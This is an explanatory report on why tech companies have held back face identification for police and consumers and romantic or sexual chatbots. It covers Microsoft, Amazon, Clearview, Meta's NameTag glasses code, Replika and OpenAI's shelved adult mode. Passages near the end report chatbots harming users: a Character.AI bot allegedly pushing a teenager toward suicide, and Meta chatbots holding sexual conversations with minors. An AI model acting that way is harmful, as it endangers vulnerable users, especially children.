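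Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to police until there was a national law governing it. It has kept that promise for six years because Congress has never passed such a law. The condition also made the promise unusually durable, since Microsoft would have to explain breaking its word if it started selling to police without one. Amazon's promise had a one-year limit, so the company had to decide again in 2021.

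### The companies police bought from

Amazon, IBM and Microsoft were never the main suppliers of face recognition to American police. Many departments used software from NEC of Japan, Idemia of France or Cognitec of Germany, often through an American reseller such as DataWorks Plus. Detroit got its system in 2017 and used it in 117 investigations in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*. The promises did not require departments like Detroit's to change anything.

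Clearview AI, a New York start-up, collected billions of photos from websites and social media without asking the people in them. This gave police a new ability to search for people who had never been arrested. The New York Times revealed in January 2020 that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had tried the service. Clearview told the BBC in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for US police, and a year later its chief executive put the number at two million. Both figures come from the company, which has an interest in looking popular.

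In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 20 of 42 federal agencies with law enforcement officers used face recognition, and ten had used Clearview. In 2023 it reported that agencies in the justice and homeland security departments had run about 60,000 searches before requiring any staff training in the technology.

In 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began scanning people's faces on the street with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares them with government photos, including those taken at borders. The Department of Homeland Security named NEC as the app's supplier in January 2026. Illinois and Chicago said in a lawsuit that month that the app had been used more than 100,000 times. The news site 404 Media reported that it had returned two different names for the same detained woman. ICE also signed a contract worth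 up to $9.2 million with Clearview in September 2025.

Nobody keeps a national count of police face recognition searches, so it is impossible to measure exactly what the promises changed. They may have prevented some use. Rekognition was cheap (the ACLU's test cost $12.33), and a small sheriff's office could set it up without a large contract. Some offices that would have tried it in 2021 probably never bought an alternative. But Clearview's reported growth and the scale of Mobile Fortify suggest that overall use rose considerably, and most departments did not need to change seller.

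Much of the difference in how these companies acted comes from how much business they would lose by giving up police sales. Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud services to nearly every kind of business, and Amazon had faced protests from its employees, shareholders and civil rights groups over a product that earned it little. For Clearview, police are the main market. Its expected legal and reputational losses (L in the two-firm example) may have been high too, since it faced lawsuits and fines in several countries, but giving up police sales would have meant losing most of its business.

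### What police gain and who gets arrested

Police forces argue that face recognition gives them leads they would not otherwise have, particularly in violent crime, child abuse and trafficking cases. Some of the best figures come from London, where the Metropolitan Police scanned about three million passing faces with NEC software in the year to September 2025, made 962 arrests and recorded ten false alerts. Eight of the ten involved Black people, though ten cases are too few to show how biased the system is.

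Shaun Thompson, a community worker, was among the people London's cameras had earlier misidentified. The system mistook him for his brother, who was on a police watchlist, and officers stopped him. Thompson challenged the force's policy, but the High Court upheld it in April 2026, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*.

London's results do not apply well to American detective work. The Metropolitan Police choose where to put their cameras and compare faces with a limited watchlist. American investigators often compare a blurry still with millions of photos. The person they want may not be in any of them, but the software will usually return its closest candidates anyway.

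Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area, spent about 30 hours in custody in January 2020 because Michigan's face recognition system had linked his old driver's licence photo to a still of a shoplifter. The Michigan State Police had run the search for Detroit detectives. Detroit police then put his picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the shoplifter only on video. She picked Williams, but her choice did not independently confirm the match, because the software had already selected him for resembling the man in the video.

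James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, blamed sloppy detective work and said the technology had not failed. He was partly right, since the detectives ignored their own standards. But software that reliably finds look-alikes makes this mistake more likely, and officers who trust a computer's match may check less carefully. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police can no longer arrest someone on a face recognition result alone or go straight from a result to a line-up.

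The Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests by January 2025, most of them of Black people. It also found that 15 police departments had arrested people based on a software match, without first gathering other evidence. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, because police often don't tell defendants that they used face recognition. The known cases are few compared with perhaps millions of searches, but nobody can work out an error rate because there is no count of searches or of the arrests that followed.

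### Why Congress did not act, and what cities did

Amazon and Microsoft both tied their promises to action by Congress. The police reform bill that Democrats introduced in June 2020 would have limited federal officers' use of face recognition and banned its use with body cameras, according to Michigan Public (2020). The House passed the bill in 2020 and again in 2021, but it failed in the Senate, where the two parties could not agree on wider questions such as when people may sue individual officers. Even if it had become law, it might not have met Microsoft's condition, because it would not have restricted most use by local police.

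Separate bills to halt federal use never came to a vote. One reason is that those calling on Congress to act disagreed about what the law should do. Amazon and Microsoft asked for rules under which police could use the technology responsibly, while the ACLU and its allies wanted police to stop using it.

By May 2021, 15 cities and towns, including San Francisco, Boston and Minneapolis, and the states of Virginia and Vermont had banned or limited police use of face recognition, according to the ACLU's list. Unlike a company's promise, a local ban applies to the buyer, so a police department cannot avoid it by choosing another seller.

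The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had got around local bans on face recognition by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Virginia and New Orleans loosened their rules in 2022 as worries about crime grew. California's three-year ban on face recognition in body cameras expired at the start of 2023. State legislatures have since preferred conditions to bans, such as requiring a warrant or restricting searches to serious crimes. About 15 states limited police use by the end of 2024.

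The ACLU sued Clearview under Illinois's biometric privacy law. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide. It also agreed not to sell to any police force in Illinois until 2027.

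## Why can't mainstream consumer products name a stranger?

Many consumer products recognise faces, but as of December 2026 the largest American companies let theirs name only people whom someone has already labelled. Anyone can still pay a specialist website to search for a stranger's photo. But the restriction has probably helped keep glasses that name passers-by as the wearer looks at them, a more intrusive form of face identification, off the market.

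### What consumers can use now

| Product | Whose face it recognises | What it does with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's and Google's photo apps | People the user has labelled | Groups their pictures without a name |
| Amazon's Ring doorbells and cameras | Up to 50 people the owner has labelled | Scans the face but gives no name |
| ChatGPT | No private individuals | Describes the person and refuses to identify them |
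| Meta's smart glasses | Nobody | Describe the scene |
| PimEyes, a face search website | Anyone with photos on the open web | Finds web pages that often reveal a name |

The products that recognise labelled people match faces in much the same way as police systems, but against far fewer stored faces. A camera that can announce the owner's sister could announce a stranger if someone added the stranger's name and photo. The companies mostly hold back the collection of names and faces, since their products already contain the matching software.

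The limit is also mainly American. The investigative group Bellingcat found in 2019 that Yandex, Russia's largest search engine, was unusually good at finding other photos of the same person.

### Google builds it first

In May 2011, Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, told a technology conference that the company had built face identification and withheld it. As far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop. He worried about face recognition being combined with phone tracking, and he predicted that another company would eventually do what Google had declined to do.

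Google's decision not to let users identify strangers from photos is one of the clearest cases of restraint by any AI company. Its Goggles app already identified landmarks and book covers from phone pictures, so Google had an obvious place to add the feature. No federal law prohibited it. Illinois had passed a biometric privacy law in 2008, but nobody had yet used it against a large technology company. Google made an exception for familiar faces, and its Picasa software kept grouping and labelling people in users' own albums.

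Google faced the question again with Glass, a headset with a small camera and display. In May 2013, members of Congress asked the company whether Glass would identify people. Two weeks later, Google said it would not approve any face recognition apps for Glass "at this time" and wanted strong privacy protections first. A start-up called FacialNetwork nevertheless demonstrated NameTag, an app that would match faces seen through Glass with online profiles. Meta later used the same name internally for a similar idea.

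Google could keep unapproved Glass apps out of its own store, but technically skilled owners could install them by other means. The ban faced little commercial pressure because Glass sold poorly and Google stopped selling it to consumers in January 2015.

### Facebook deletes a billion templates

In 2010, by contrast, Facebook began suggesting the names of users' friends in newly uploaded photos, which required storing a template of each friend's face. It withdrew the feature in Europe in 2012 under pressure from the Irish data protection regulator but kept it elsewhere.

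In November 2021, days after Facebook renamed itself Meta, the company announced that it would shut down Facebook's face recognition system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in. Meta said it had to weigh useful applications against growing public concern, and that regulators had not yet provided clear rules.

The deletion was a sacrifice, since Meta would have to collect the templates again if it changed its mind. But Weeks notes in *Meta’s plan to launch facial recognition while we’re distracted* that Meta kept DeepFace, the algorithm behind the system, and promised only to move towards a narrower set of uses. In 2024 Meta began using face recognition again, to catch scam advertisements that show celebrities and to help people recover locked accounts.

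### What a face costs in Illinois and Texas

Meta's announcement came nine months after a judge approved its $650 million settlement of a lawsuit over the same feature. The users sued under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to get a person's written consent before it collects a scan of their face. People can sue a company for $1,000 if it violates their rights negligently, or $5,000 if it does so recklessly or on purpose. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that they do not have to show any further harm.

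These sums grow quickly when a product has millions of users. The case covered roughly seven million people in Illinois, so at one violation each, Facebook faced damages of about $7 billion at the lower rate and $35 billion at the higher one. The settlement was a small fraction of either amount, but still a lot to pay for a feature that brought in no revenue of its own.

Texas has a similar law under which only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Texas sued Meta in 2022, after the shutdown, and Meta agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion over five years. That brought Meta's total under the two laws to $2.05 billion. Google paid $100 million in Illinois over face grouping in Google Photos. It also agreed in 2025 to pay Texas $1.375 billion over several privacy complaints, including one about biometric data.

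Both states allow face identification with consent, which a company can get from a user and might get from the user's friends. But it has no practical way to get consent from everyone who walks past someone wearing smart glasses. Facebook and Google paid these sums over features that mostly recognised people their users knew, so their lawyers presumably regard naming strangers as even riskier.

The law is less clear about face data that stays on the user's phone. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court rejected a claim over the fingerprint and face data that unlock Apple's devices, partly because the data stayed on the owner's device and under the owner's control. A company could try the same defence for glasses that match faces on the wearer's phone. However, unlike Apple's customers, bystanders would not have chosen to be scanned.

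### OpenAI teaches its model to refuse

OpenAI faced this problem in 2023, when it gave GPT-4 the ability to interpret images. An early partner was Be My Eyes, a Danish company whose app helps blind people understand what is in front of them. OpenAI found that the model could identify some people and trained it to decline to do so.

According to the system card it published that September, OpenAI tested the model on photos of celebrities, members of Congress and OpenAI employees, with the employees standing in for private individuals. The model refused more than 98% of requests to identify the people pictured, and the share it identified correctly fell to zero.

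OpenAI held back a less capable feature than Google did. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told The New York Times that the model mainly recognised people with a large presence online and was less comprehensive than dedicated face search tools. A language model learns to recognise famous faces because its training data contains many captioned photos of them. To name ordinary people reliably, OpenAI would have needed to add a face database, which it had not built.

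The refusal still has some value, because a chatbot that can search the web might identify someone by combining a face with a uniform or a street sign. According to Anthropic's documentation, its Claude models also refuse to name people in images. A chatbot company loses little business by refusing, because few customers choose an assistant for its ability to recognise passers-by.

### NameTag

Meta had more to gain from face recognition than the chatbot companies. It leads the market for smart glasses, and the feature would give wearers who forget names a reason to keep their glasses on. Meta considered face recognition for its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021 but dropped the idea because of technical difficulties and ethical concerns, according to The New York Times.

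In February 2026, the Times reported that Meta was planning the feature again, under the internal name Name Tag. Meta had discussed recognising the wearer's connections on its services, and strangers with public accounts on services such as Instagram. The newspaper's sources said the feature would not identify just anyone.

An internal Meta document from 2025, quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), described a plan to launch the feature "during a dynamic political environment", when the civil society groups likely to attack Meta would be busy with other concerns. Whoever wrote this evidently expected the feature to be unpopular and saw the critics' attention as an obstacle to plan around. The document does not show whether Meta's leadership agreed.

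EPIC, a privacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities to investigate on the day of the report. In March, 64 organisations objected in a letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2026). In April, a coalition of more than 70 organisations led by the ACLU asked Meta to halt the plan and publicly disavow it (EPIC, 2026). Meta did neither, saying it was still thinking through its options.

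On 4 June, WIRED reported that much of the system was already on people's phones as part of Meta AI, the companion app for the glasses, which had more than 50 million downloads. Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026) summarises the findings. Meta had added the main components as early as January, including three AI models. One detected a face in the camera's view, another cropped the picture to the face, and a third converted it into a faceprint. The app could then compare this with faceprints on the phone and alert the wearer to a match. By May, Meta had apparently renamed the feature "Connections" and written text inviting users to remember people they had met.

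EFF's technical staff examined the app and confirmed that it contained the code. Each faceprint consisted of 2,048 numbers, according to EFF. Ordinary users could not switch the feature on. But another researcher connected a phone to a computer, added a face to the app's database with a few commands, and found that the glasses then detected that person when they came into view. Because the system worked in at least this simple test, technical failure is an unlikely reason for holding it back, though Meta may not have considered it finished.

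The code did not show whom Meta intended NameTag to identify. The feature would have been a memory aid if its database held only people the wearer had chosen to save, but the same code would have named strangers if Meta had filled the database with public Instagram profiles. Storage would not have been much of an obstacle, because a faceprint takes up about eight kilobytes at four bytes per number, so 100,000 of them would fit in less than a gigabyte.

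Accuracy would have been a bigger problem. As a hypothetical example, suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons and the wearer passes 500 people a day. With 200 saved acquaintances, the glasses make 100,000 comparisons a day and produce a wrong name about once every ten days. With a million stored profiles, they make 500 million comparisons a day and produce an average of one false match for every person the wearer passes. A stricter threshold would help, but the software would also miss more correct matches.

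Even the memory aid would have affected strangers, because the glasses have to scan a face to determine whether the wearer knows it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* that the system also stored unrecognised faces on the phone.

Meta's spokesperson Ryan Daniels called the findings "merely evidence" that the company was exploring such features. He said nothing had shipped to consumers and Meta was not building a central face database. No working feature had shipped, but the software was on millions of phones.

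The next day, 5 June, Meta released a version of the app without the face recognition code. According to EFF, the update removed the models, the databases and the code for "Person recognized" alerts. Constantin wrote that Meta denied the timing was related to the report. The denial is hard to believe because the components had been in the app for about five months and disappeared within a day of the report.

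Meta removed the code for NameTag without promising to withhold the feature. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said the company had made no final decision "on what to do here, if anything", according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). Meta would not tell WIRED whether it planned to bring NameTag back or what had happened to any data from internal tests.

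### Meta's new glasses and Norway's proposal

NameTag was not among the headline products at Meta's annual Connect showcase in September 2026. *Everything announced at Meta Connect 2026* (Holt, 2026) highlighted virtual reality glasses and a new aviator-style Ray-Ban model. Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* described new glasses without cameras as Meta's answer to privacy concerns. Buyers worried about cameras can now choose these glasses, but that doesn't protect people who meet someone wearing glasses with cameras. There is no sign that Meta has launched NameTag since.

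Norway's government has moved towards restricting the glasses themselves. In July, the head of the country's data protection authority, Line Coll, suggested considering a halt to sales while officials studied the matter, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Datatilsynet*. The authority had not examined whether European trade rules would allow a halt. In August, the digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, said she was considering a ban on features that enable face recognition in public, according to The Straits Times' *Norway to crack down on use of smart glasses* (2026).

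Tung then left the government. Her successor, Torgeir Micaelsen, went further and announced on 5 October that the government would ask parliament for a temporary ban on AI glasses in certain places. The ban could cover schools, playgrounds, health facilities and gyms, and perhaps parks, beaches and shopping centres, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Privacy concerns put smart glasses under scrutiny as Norway seeks temporary ban* (2026). The government wants time to decide on permanent rules and does not propose a total ban.

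The October proposal restricts where people may wear the glasses, while Tung's idea in August targeted the feature. A rule about places is easier to enforce because a teacher can see whether someone in a playground is wearing smart glasses, but not which software the glasses run. But it also stops people from wearing them just to listen to music or translate a sign.

In California, by contrast, the governor had just vetoed a bill that would have penalised people for using smart glasses to record others without permission in places such as changing rooms and doctors' offices.

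### PimEyes and the student glasses

Anyone who wants to identify a stranger can use PimEyes, which began in Poland in 2017. A user uploads a photo, and the site returns other pictures that appear to show the same face, with links to the pages where they appeared, which often contain a name. Kashmir Hill of The New York Times tested the service in 2022 on a dozen consenting colleagues, and it found pictures of all of them. A subscription that revealed the links cost about $30 a month.

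PimEyes tells people to search only for themselves, but it cannot reliably tell whose photo they have uploaded. It lets people ask to have their face left out of results, and in 2023 it began blocking searches for children. Its owners have moved the business offshore, which makes it harder for American and European regulators to pursue than Meta. Like Clearview AI, which sells to police, PimEyes has built its whole business on face search, which larger companies declined to offer.

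In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected PimEyes to a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses. The glasses streamed video to Instagram, and a program detected faces in the stream and submitted them to PimEyes. A language model inferred the person's name from the resulting pages, and another website supplied an address or phone number. The details then appeared on the wearer's phone. The students identified dozens of people, some of them strangers on the Boston subway.

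They did not release their code, and they published instructions for removing oneself from the services they had used. Meta correctly pointed out that PimEyes would work with a picture from any camera, but a phone held up to a stranger's face is easier to notice than glasses. Meta's glasses show a light while recording, though some owners have disabled it. In July, Kimery (2026) reported in *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* that Meta had introduced new measures against such tampering.

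Market-level restraint has failed for photo search, since anyone with a credit card can buy the service. Live naming is still mostly off the market. The student project shows that a capable programmer can assemble it from existing parts, but far fewer people can do that than own Meta's glasses.

### Amazon brings face recognition to the doorstep

Amazon launched Familiar Faces for Ring cameras in the United States in December 2025. Owners who switch it on can label up to 50 people and get an alert that names the one at the door. Google has offered a similar feature on its Nest cameras since 2017.

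The feature scans the faces of visitors, delivery workers and neighbours, without their agreement, to check whether they match anyone the owner has labelled. It does not tell the owner who a stranger is. Amazon processes the scans on its own servers and says it deletes unlabelled faces after 30 days.

EFF notes that Ring faced a separate backlash in early 2026 over a tool for finding lost dogs, because people realised Amazon could adapt it to look for humans. Familiar Faces raises the same worry more directly, because with enough cameras and a shared list of names, Amazon could follow a person through a neighbourhood. Amazon has not announced any such plan.

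### What blind users lose

Some of the people who would benefit most from these features cannot recognise others without help. Blind people may not know who has entered a room until that person speaks. People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, can see a face but struggle to tell whose it is. Joseph DeGutis and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about 3% of adults have it, most of them mildly.

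OpenAI's first restrictions went too far for some blind users. In 2023, Jonathan Mosen, who is blind, told The New York Times that the Be My Eyes tool had stopped describing people's faces to him, even though sighted people could look at the same pictures. OpenAI later let the model describe faces without identifying them, which restored much of what he had lost.

A tool that recognises only saved acquaintances would provide most of the remaining benefit. Microsoft's Seeing AI app lets blind users teach it the faces of friends and colleagues, and OrCam, an Israeli company, sells a small camera for spectacles that does the same. People with face blindness also mainly need help recognising people they have already met. Naming strangers would be useful at a conference or a party, but most sighted people can't do that either.

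Even this limited version has to scan everyone in view, so the problem of consent remains. Micaelsen is open to a narrower exception that would let blind people use AI glasses where others may not, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Digitaliseringsministeren vurderer forbud mot KI-briller*. Meta once planned to offer Name Tag first at a conference for blind people, according to the Times. That would have reached users with a strong need, but it would also have given the company a sympathetic way to introduce a feature it meant to sell to everyone.

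### Inspection, law or the company's own judgement?

Google's decision in 2011 is the best evidence that a company held this feature back on its own judgement. Nobody had sued Google over the technology or exposed it as a secret project, and outsiders learned of it because Schmidt chose to mention it. Google may also have feared for its reputation, since it was already in trouble because its Street View cars had collected data from home wireless networks.

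Amazon does not offer Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, which restricts private use of face recognition. The law explains this pattern better than an ethical objection to scanning visitors without their consent, which would apply in Ohio too. Amazon can exclude specific places because a doorbell stays where its owner installs it. But a person from Ohio can wear glasses in Chicago, so a few strict states can make a face recognition feature for glasses risky across the whole country.

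But Meta kept developing NameTag after agreeing to both settlements, though their cost may have affected the design. Keeping faceprints on the phone instead of in a central database is good for privacy, and a company hoping to rely on the reasoning in *Barnett* would also do it.

Meta almost certainly removed the code when it did because outsiders had inspected it. Researchers could take the matching software apart because Meta had put it on customers' phones. If Meta had run the same models on its own servers, WIRED and EFF would probably have found much less. Inspection also depends on reporters continuing to look, and it cannot reveal what a company keeps in its laboratory.

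The memo suggests that Meta saw bad publicity as a large part of the downside of launching. Laws last longer than bad publicity, which is why EFF wants privacy laws that let ordinary people sue. Until more states or Congress pass them, Meta could restore NameTag with another app update, and it has not promised to leave the feature out.

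## Have companies held back from romantic and sexual chatbots?

Adults can easily find a chatbot that will have sexual conversations, because xAI and many smaller companies offer one. Most of the largest developers do not, and OpenAI shelved its plan to do so. Limits for under-18s are much more common. Between August 2025 and August 2026, Meta, Character.AI and OpenAI all cut back what their chatbots would do with teenagers.

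Withholding a romantic chatbot from adults is harder to justify than withholding glasses that identify strangers, because the chatbot mainly affects the person who chose to use it, while the glasses affect people who never agreed to take part. But a person harmed by a chatbot is also a customer, and they or their parents can sue the company.

### Replika drops erotic role-play for seven weeks

Replika, an app from the American company Luka, lets users design a chatbot and treat it as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. It had two million users in early 2023, 250,000 of them paying, according to *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023). Making the chatbot a romantic partner cost $69.99 a year.

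On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns* reports the authority's complaint that Replika asked new users only for a name, email address and gender, and did not block people who said they were underage. Luka had 20 days to respond and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

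Luka switched off erotic role-play at about the same time, in Italy and elsewhere. Chatbots that had exchanged explicit messages with their users for years began to change the subject. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, told Tong that neither the Italian order nor investors had caused the change. She said she wanted to set safety standards and allow nothing more explicit than "PG-13 romance".

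The order very likely played a part, because the removal followed it within days. But it did not require Luka to remove anything for adults in Denver, and better age checks would have addressed the complaint about children. According to The Decoder, Kuyda also said that Replika could not yet make unfiltered conversation safe for everyone. Investors may have mattered more than she admitted. Tong noted that many leading venture capital firms avoid anything close to pornography, and that Character.AI raised more than $200 million soon after removing pornographic content from its app. Character.AI replied that it had never supported such content.

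Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, said the company had put more emphasis on sexual role-play after seeing that it sold subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that the company had lured users with promises of sex. If Rodichev was right, Luka gave up a good part of what its customers were paying for.

On 24 March, Kuyda let everyone who had joined before 1 February return to the old version. Newer customers could not, but Luka promised them a separate app for romance, which it released that summer as Blush. Kuyda said in a Reuters story, *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*, that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back by the next day. Many users had probably not heard about the option by then, so the figure is a poor measure of how many wanted it.

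### How users reacted

The best evidence on the removal comes from De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. They collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 users from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used language models to classify each post's tone and emotion.

| | Before the removal | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
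| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Negative posts rose from about 25% of the total to 38%. The researchers found no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update, so the removal very likely caused most of the increase. They read 100 of the posts the software had classed as sad. In 60, the writer was sad about changes to their Replika, and in 40 the writer described losing it altogether.

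These numbers show that many forum users were distressed, but they don't measure how common distress was among Replika's two million users, because people who post on a fan forum are more attached than most users and angry people post more. Mentions of mental health problems rose fivefold as a share of posts but stayed below 1%.

De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed 101 Replika users, mostly recruited on the same forums. They felt closer to their chatbot than to a close friend, but not closer than to a close relative. In a later experiment, 320 users of various companion apps were asked to imagine an update. People whose imagined companion turned cold rated their mourning at 51 out of 100 on average, compared with 8 when nothing changed. When the company also offered to restore the old version, the average was 39. That supports Kuyda's decision to let people go back, but it suggests that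 a company does better to decide what it will allow before users grow attached.

### OpenAI announces an adult mode

OpenAI had kept ChatGPT away from explicit sexual content since its launch. In February 2025 the company loosened its written rules for how its models should behave and was considering a less restricted setting for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. That August, Sam Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI had resisted products that would raise growth or revenue but work against its long-term mission. Asked for an example, he said the company hadn't yet put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT (O'Brien, 2025, *Dating chatbot expert*).

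Two months later, on 14 October, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults in December. He said OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age ratings for films. The announcement surprised his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

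Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says OpenAI planned to allow only text, which is narrower than a sexbot avatar. Altman could therefore argue that he had not contradicted himself, but the plan still reversed a long-standing limit on a feature he expected to bring in users and money.

OpenAI did not launch adult mode in December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, moved the launch to early 2026, according to Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content*. In early March, OpenAI postponed it again, saying it had work that mattered to more users. On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely and wanted to do long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

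OpenAI had still not set a launch date for ChatGPT's adult-content mode in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and there is no sign that it has launched the mode since. It also has not promised to withhold the mode permanently.

### What stopped adult mode?

Reports offered at least six explanations, and OpenAI's own statements cover only some of them.

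On the day of Altman's announcement, OpenAI also introduced an eight-member council to advise it on wellbeing and AI. In January 2026 the members unanimously opposed the plan, warning that users could become emotionally dependent and that children would find a way to access the feature. One member mentioned people who had died by suicide after growing attached to ChatGPT and said OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the council that it would go ahead anyway, so the advice alone did not stop the plan.

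Some staff also objected because they worried about compulsive use, increasingly extreme content and people withdrawing from real relationships. Ryan Beiermeister, then vice president of product policy, spoke out against adult mode and later lost her job. According to TechSpot, OpenAI says it fired her over a sex discrimination complaint against her, not over her opposition, and she denies the allegation.

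Age checks were a more practical obstacle. OpenAI estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT, and at one point its system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that would have meant about 12 million misclassified minors. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no system could be perfect. The company could have caught more minors by treating users of uncertain age as under 18, but more adults would then have had to prove their age.

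The models were also hard to control. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI had trained them to avoid sexual content, and that when engineers added sexual material to the training data, the models produced scenes of incest and bestiality that the engineers struggled to filter out. OpenAI therefore had no finished feature to withhold, so this is a less clear case of restraint than Voice Engine.

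OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it had just told investors that the suits were among the main risks to its business. Some investors asked why OpenAI would endanger its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

The investors had a point about the money. About 29 million people actively used chatbots made for romantic or sexual bonding in late 2025, according to research by Zilan Qian of Oxford University's China Policy Lab that O'Brien cites. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, so even if it had gained all 29 million, its audience would have grown by only about 3%. Companion users seem more willing to pay: one in eight Replika users subscribed in 2023, compared with about one in 18 ChatGPT users in 2026. But if all of Replika's subscribers had paid the annual fee, they would have brought in about $17.5 million a year,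 a trivial sum for OpenAI.

Finally, OpenAI was cutting back more widely. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) reports that in the same week, the company announced it would close its video app Sora and scaled back shopping in ChatGPT. It wanted to concentrate on business customers and coding, where Anthropic was gaining, and was apparently preparing to go public. Gus Hurwitz, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that he would first view the decision on erotica as purely commercial.

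OpenAI's March review of all its side projects is probably the best explanation of when it changed its mind about adult mode. It already knew about the advisers' objections and most of the lawsuits in January, and it continued with the project anyway. The safety problems probably made adult mode an easy project to cut, because they raised the cost of finishing it and the risk of launching it. OpenAI could revive it if age checks improve or growth slows.

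### What other developers offer adults

xAI had moved first among the large developers. In July 2025 it introduced a companion mode, a chatbot setting designed for friendship, romance or sexual conversation. It included Ani, a highly sexualised anime character, as Fortune (2025) described. Users could raise a relationship score with Ani to unlock more intimate behaviour.

| Developer | Romantic or sexual chat for adults |
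|---|---|
| xAI | Offers companions that flirt with paying subscribers |
| Meta | Allowed romantic role-play under its 2025 guidelines |
| OpenAI | Shelved its planned adult mode |
| Google | Bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification |
| Anthropic | Lists erotic chats among banned uses |
| Microsoft | Says it will not provide erotica |

Microsoft made the firmest public statement. Nine days after Altman's announcement, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that the company would not provide erotica and that other companies would build it. Microsoft owned a large share of OpenAI, so it stood to profit indirectly if OpenAI's adult mode succeeded.

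Anthropic and Microsoft probably gave up little, since both sell largely to businesses. Anthropic reported in 2025 that romantic or sexual role-play made up less than 0.1% of conversations with its Claude models, though its ban on erotic chats must have helped keep the share low. Google and Meta could gain far more consumers from such chatbots.

xAI's head start did not pull the others along in the end. Altman's announcement came three months after Ani's, and Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Fortune that OpenAI had seen strong demand from users. But OpenAI then withdrew, and its investors could see the trouble that Grok's sexualised image edits had brought xAI.

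People who want erotic chat have many other apps to choose from. Nomi, a companion app restricted to adults, lets users form romantic relationships with its chatbots. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found that people who complained about new filters on Character.AI or Replika often asked for or recommended apps with looser moderation.

OpenAI's decision still made some difference, because many ChatGPT users would never install a specialist app. An adult mode would have let hundreds of millions of people turn on erotic chat by changing one setting.

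Payment companies can also limit what smaller suppliers offer. Civitai, a site for AI-generated art that allowed sexual content, blocked deepfakes of real people in 2025 under pressure from credit card processors and a new federal law. O'Brien reported that its engagement then fell. The processors objected to abusive images, though, and most companion apps still take cards.

### Limits for under-18s

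Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbot characters, and it became popular with teenagers. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot modelled on a "Game of Thrones" character had formed a sexually abusive relationship with him and pushed him to kill himself. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

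In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would hold sexual conversations with accounts registered to minors, sometimes in the licensed voices of celebrities such as John Cena. In August, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages, which the company's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved. The rulebook allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages allowing this were a mistake, and deleted them after Reuters asked about them.

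The rulebook is unusually good evidence because it shows what Meta had decided to allow. Most companies can blame harmful output on a failed filter, but a filter that let this material through would have been working as Meta's rules specified.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots and protected children, but it did not ban anything. The companies included Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI, xAI and Google's parent, Alphabet.

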